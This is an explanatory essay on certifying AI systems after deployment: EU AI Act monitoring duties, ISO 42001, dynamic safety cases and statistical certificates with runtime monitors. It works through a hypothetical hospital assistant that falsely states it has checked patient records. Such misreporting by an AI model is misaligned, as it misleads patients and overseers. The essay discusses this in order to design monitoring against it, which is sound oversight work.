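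CERRE also describes an imaginary hospital where one AI system scores patients' risk before surgery and another uses the score to decide how sensitive its ward alarms should be. The maker of the first system releases an update, under a plan declared in advance, that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system is unchanged, but nobody has validated it on the new scores, and its alarms may get worse. Both systems would keep their approval even if patients became less safe. Article 72 requires an analysis of interactions with other AI systems "where relevant", but it doesn't specify which maker should have caught this problem.

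### When the EU duties apply

Most of this is not yet enforceable. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance and template for monitoring plans |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for the listed uses |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties begin for AI in regulated products |
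| 2 August 2030 | Older high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply |

The amendment did not postpone the articles on monitoring and incident reports. Digital Policy Alert, a policy tracker, reads them as applying since 2 August 2026 to AI in regulated products. This is a possible literal reading, but the amendment did postpone the rules that define a high-risk system and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't list these duties among the rules enforceable since August 2026. In practice, providers probably have little to comply with under these articles before December 2027.

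Other high-risk systems already in use when the duties begin fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private hospital that launched its assistant in 2027 would therefore have a reason to call every later change minor.

The work needed to support the Act is also late. The European Commission published draft guidance on incident reports in 2025, but it had not published the final version when the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) reviewed progress after the amendment. Several governments had not yet named their supervisory authorities, and the technical standards that providers are supposed to follow were behind schedule.

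### Certificates for the organisation

Companies can already get a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 standard for managing AI within an organisation. Auditors examine areas such as responsibilities, risk assessments and internal reviews, normally in a three-year cycle with yearly checks. Gauci (2026) notes in *Monitoring AI Systems In Production* that the standard also requires documented monitoring processes, while NIST has found that validated monitoring methods don't yet exist. An auditor can therefore confirm that a company has a monitoring procedure and follows it, even if no one has shown that the procedure works.

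The certificate doesn't show that any particular AI system is accurate, robust or honest. Anthropic announced in January 2025 that it had one. Server faults degraded Claude's answers that August, but this didn't contradict the certificate, which had never covered the quality of answers. A hospital choosing a supplier can still give the certificate some weight as evidence of good working habits.

### Safety cases that update themselves

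An organisation can also keep the argument for a system's safety current. Cârlan, Gomez and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, propose a partly automated way to do this, using methods from self-driving cars. At the hospital it would work roughly as follows:

1. Engineers write the safety case in a form that software can read, with links from each claim to its evidence and to the parts of the system it depends on.
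2. They give claims safety performance indicators, which are measurements with thresholds. For the claim that the log shows every opening of a record, the indicator could be the daily share of openings that appear in the record system but not in the log.
3. When a measurement crosses its threshold, or a part changes, the software marks every claim that depends on it.
4. People decide whether to repair the system, revise the argument or stop the service.

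If the log began to miss openings, the hospital would see at once that its count of false statements was also in doubt. This is much better than a document that someone rereads once a year. But software can detect only the failure of a known assumption, not a hazard that nobody wrote down, and Cârlan and colleagues stress that the initial argument still has to be right. They demonstrated the approach on a template safety case for AI-assisted cyberattacks, not on a developer's live data.

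Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, list certification over a system's whole life among the unsolved problems and want specifications to evolve along with the model and the evidence from its operation. But if the hospital loosened its limit each time the assistant exceeded it, the safety case would stay up to date without protecting anyone. The evidence can update automatically, but a change to the limit should need the certifier's agreement.

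### A statistical certificate with a runtime monitor

Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, complain that AI laws demand safety without stating an acceptable failure rate. Their remedy separates the choice of a number from its measurement:

1. A regulator publicly fixes the highest acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs it applies to. For a car's emergency braking, the range might cover glare, scratches on the lens and sensor noise.
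2. An assessor takes many images that the system classifies correctly, such as pictures of pedestrians, and makes many slightly disturbed copies of each.
3. For each copy, software records how confident the network is in its best wrong answer. If these values follow a normal distribution, the assessor can calculate the chance that a disturbance will cause an error.
4. The assessor averages these chances over all the images and uses Hoeffding's inequality to add a margin for sampling luck.
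5. If the total is within the limit, the system gets its certificate. In use, a monitor watches for conditions outside the certified range, such as extreme weather, and switches to a safe fallback.

The assessor does not need access to the model's internals and can repeat the procedure after each update, which would suit a hospital that rents its model. But Levy and Perl use aviation's limit of one in a billion, at 99% confidence, as their example and do not calculate how many samples it would require.

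Hoeffding's inequality puts the chance that the true average exceeds the measured one by t or more at no more than exp(−2nt²), where n is the number of independent samples. Setting this to 0.01 gives

n = ln 100 ÷ (2t²)

With t = 10⁻⁹, n is about 2.3 × 10¹⁸, which would take a computer testing a million images a second about 73,000 years. With the same limit and confidence, the failure-free bound requires ln 100 ÷ 10⁻⁹, or about 4.6 × 10⁹ tests, which the same computer would finish in 77 minutes.

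Hoeffding's inequality requires so many samples because it allows for results that vary as much as possible, while results that are nearly always "no failure" hardly vary. The failure-free bound uses that fact, but it requires that no test fails. Even with this bound, someone would have to collect 4.6 billion independent and realistic images. At the hospital's limit of 1 in 10,000 and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's inequality would require about 150 million statements about records, which the assistant would take over 100 years to make. The failure-free bound would require about 30,000, which the assistant would make in a little over a week.

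Assuming a normal distribution causes another problem. In tests on small networks with known exact answers, the method's estimates were off by less than 1%. If that means one percentage point, the error could be ten million times as large as the failure rate in question. The method also fits language models poorly. When researchers added random typing errors to sentences, the values often failed the test for a normal distribution, so the formal guarantee no longer held. In one such trial the estimate was still only 0.17 percentage points from the truth, but this exceeds the 0.1% failure rate the hospital's robustness claim allows for misspelt drug names and similar cases.

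Levy and Perl acknowledge most of these limits and present their braking example as a proof of concept. Two parts of their proposal are still worth keeping. It requires someone accountable to choose the number publicly before anyone measures the system, and its certificate lists the conditions the runtime monitor has to watch for.

### A certificate for the hospital's assistant

A certifier could combine these ideas in a document like this:

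| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | At most 1 in 10,000 of the assistant's statements that it has checked a patient's record is false |
| Conditions | Adult patients writing in English through the hospital's chat window, with the model, instructions and record tool in the release file |
| Duration | 1 July to 30 September, with no automatic renewal |
| Required monitoring | Software compares every claimed check with the log. Pharmacists read all flags the same day. Each month, staff plant 100 false statements, and the monitor must flag at least 96. Separate logging software sends the counts to the certifier daily |
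| Events that suspend it | Eight confirmed false statements in a calendar week, or 30 in the quarter; an untested change to a listed part; a failed planting test; a day without data |

The limit is 30 because, by the earlier calculation, 29 or fewer confirmed statements support the claim if the monitor catches 90% of them. The planting test checks whether it does. A monitor that caught only 90% would pass the test in about one month out of 42.

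The weekly limit is meant to catch sudden faults. An assistant making false statements at exactly the permitted rate would reach the limit by chance in about 6% of quarters. If an update made false statements ten times as common as the claim allows, pharmacists would confirm about 3.6 a day, and suspension would usually follow within about three days. By then roughly a dozen patients would have believed a check had been done when it hadn't, so the certificate doesn't replace testing an update before release.

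The certificate doesn't cover flattery, withheld warnings or wrong doses. The hospital should show the exact claim that was certified in the chat window, because patients would otherwise assume "certified" covers them all.

### Whether monitoring can sustain a certificate

A certificate that remains valid between assessments relies on this argument:

1. If the claim stops being true, monitoring reveals this before much harm is done.
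2. Someone has checked the monitor itself, and keeps checking it.
3. The certifier receives the monitoring data, including unwelcome results.
4. Someone can suspend the certificate, and the system then stops or falls back to something safe.
5. Updates come no faster than the certifier can reassess them.
6. The certificate therefore stays valid while the system runs.

Whether monitoring reveals a failure depends on the safety claim being certified. If a system makes a false statement about a record, checking the log exposes it within seconds, and a few such errors are tolerable while staff react. Delayed harm, such as a stroke months after bad advice, would probably never appear in the monitoring data. Certifying that a system won't cause a catastrophe requires strong evidence before release, because monitoring would detect the failure too late.

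Checking the monitor is feasible for the record claim, because ordinary software does most of the monitoring and the planted statements test the rest. Levy and Perl's certificate covers behaviour only under the stated conditions. It relies on the monitor to detect when the system leaves those conditions, but doesn't certify that the monitor can. At the hospital, the monitor would have to recognise every parent who asks about a child from an adult's account.

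Certifiers seldom get the data they need. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of tools for running machine learning responsibly. The tools often monitor, document or control separate parts of a system, but rarely connect what happens in operation with the evidence for compliance and the people accountable. Many studies describe prototypes, and fewer test them in realistic conditions. Under Article 72, the provider gathers the data and evaluates its own compliance. Companies may also leave things out. Cruise's early reports to the federal regulator about its 2023 robotaxi accident in San Francisco did not mention that the car had dragged the pedestrian. Cruise later admitted filing a false report and agreed to a $500,000 fine. This is why the hospital's draft has separate software send the counts and treats a missing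 day of counts as grounds for suspension.

A hosted chat service, unlike a downloaded model, is technically easy to suspend, but suspension can still burden the hospital. If the assistant stopped and one conversation in ten became a three-minute call, pharmacists would spend 100 more hours a day on calls, and managers would look for reasons to keep the service running. Suspending only part of the service would be more credible. Ordinary software could disable the record tool and block any reply that mentions a record, while the assistant went on answering general questions. Withdrawing a certificate doesn't stop the service, so the certifier also needs a contract or a law that makes the hospital act.

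The pace of updates is the hardest problem. The outside review of DeepMind's safety case took three months, while a new ChatGPT model appeared every two or three months, so a review that thorough would often end after the company had replaced the model. Under EU guidance for products in general, which CERRE describes, a maker that modifies a product need not repeat tests on aspects the change didn't affect. This works for a kettle with a new handle, but a retrained model may behave differently on any input, so the certifier would have to repeat all the tests.

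The tests for the record claim can be repeated because software can run and score the roughly 150,000 staged conversations they require. Live conversations would be more realistic, but testing a new version on 1% of patients would take about two years to produce 30,000 statements about records. The hospital should therefore ask for a contract that requires the developer to give notice of every change and keep the old version running until the new one has passed. If the developer refuses, the certifier can't know which system it is certifying and shouldn't sign.
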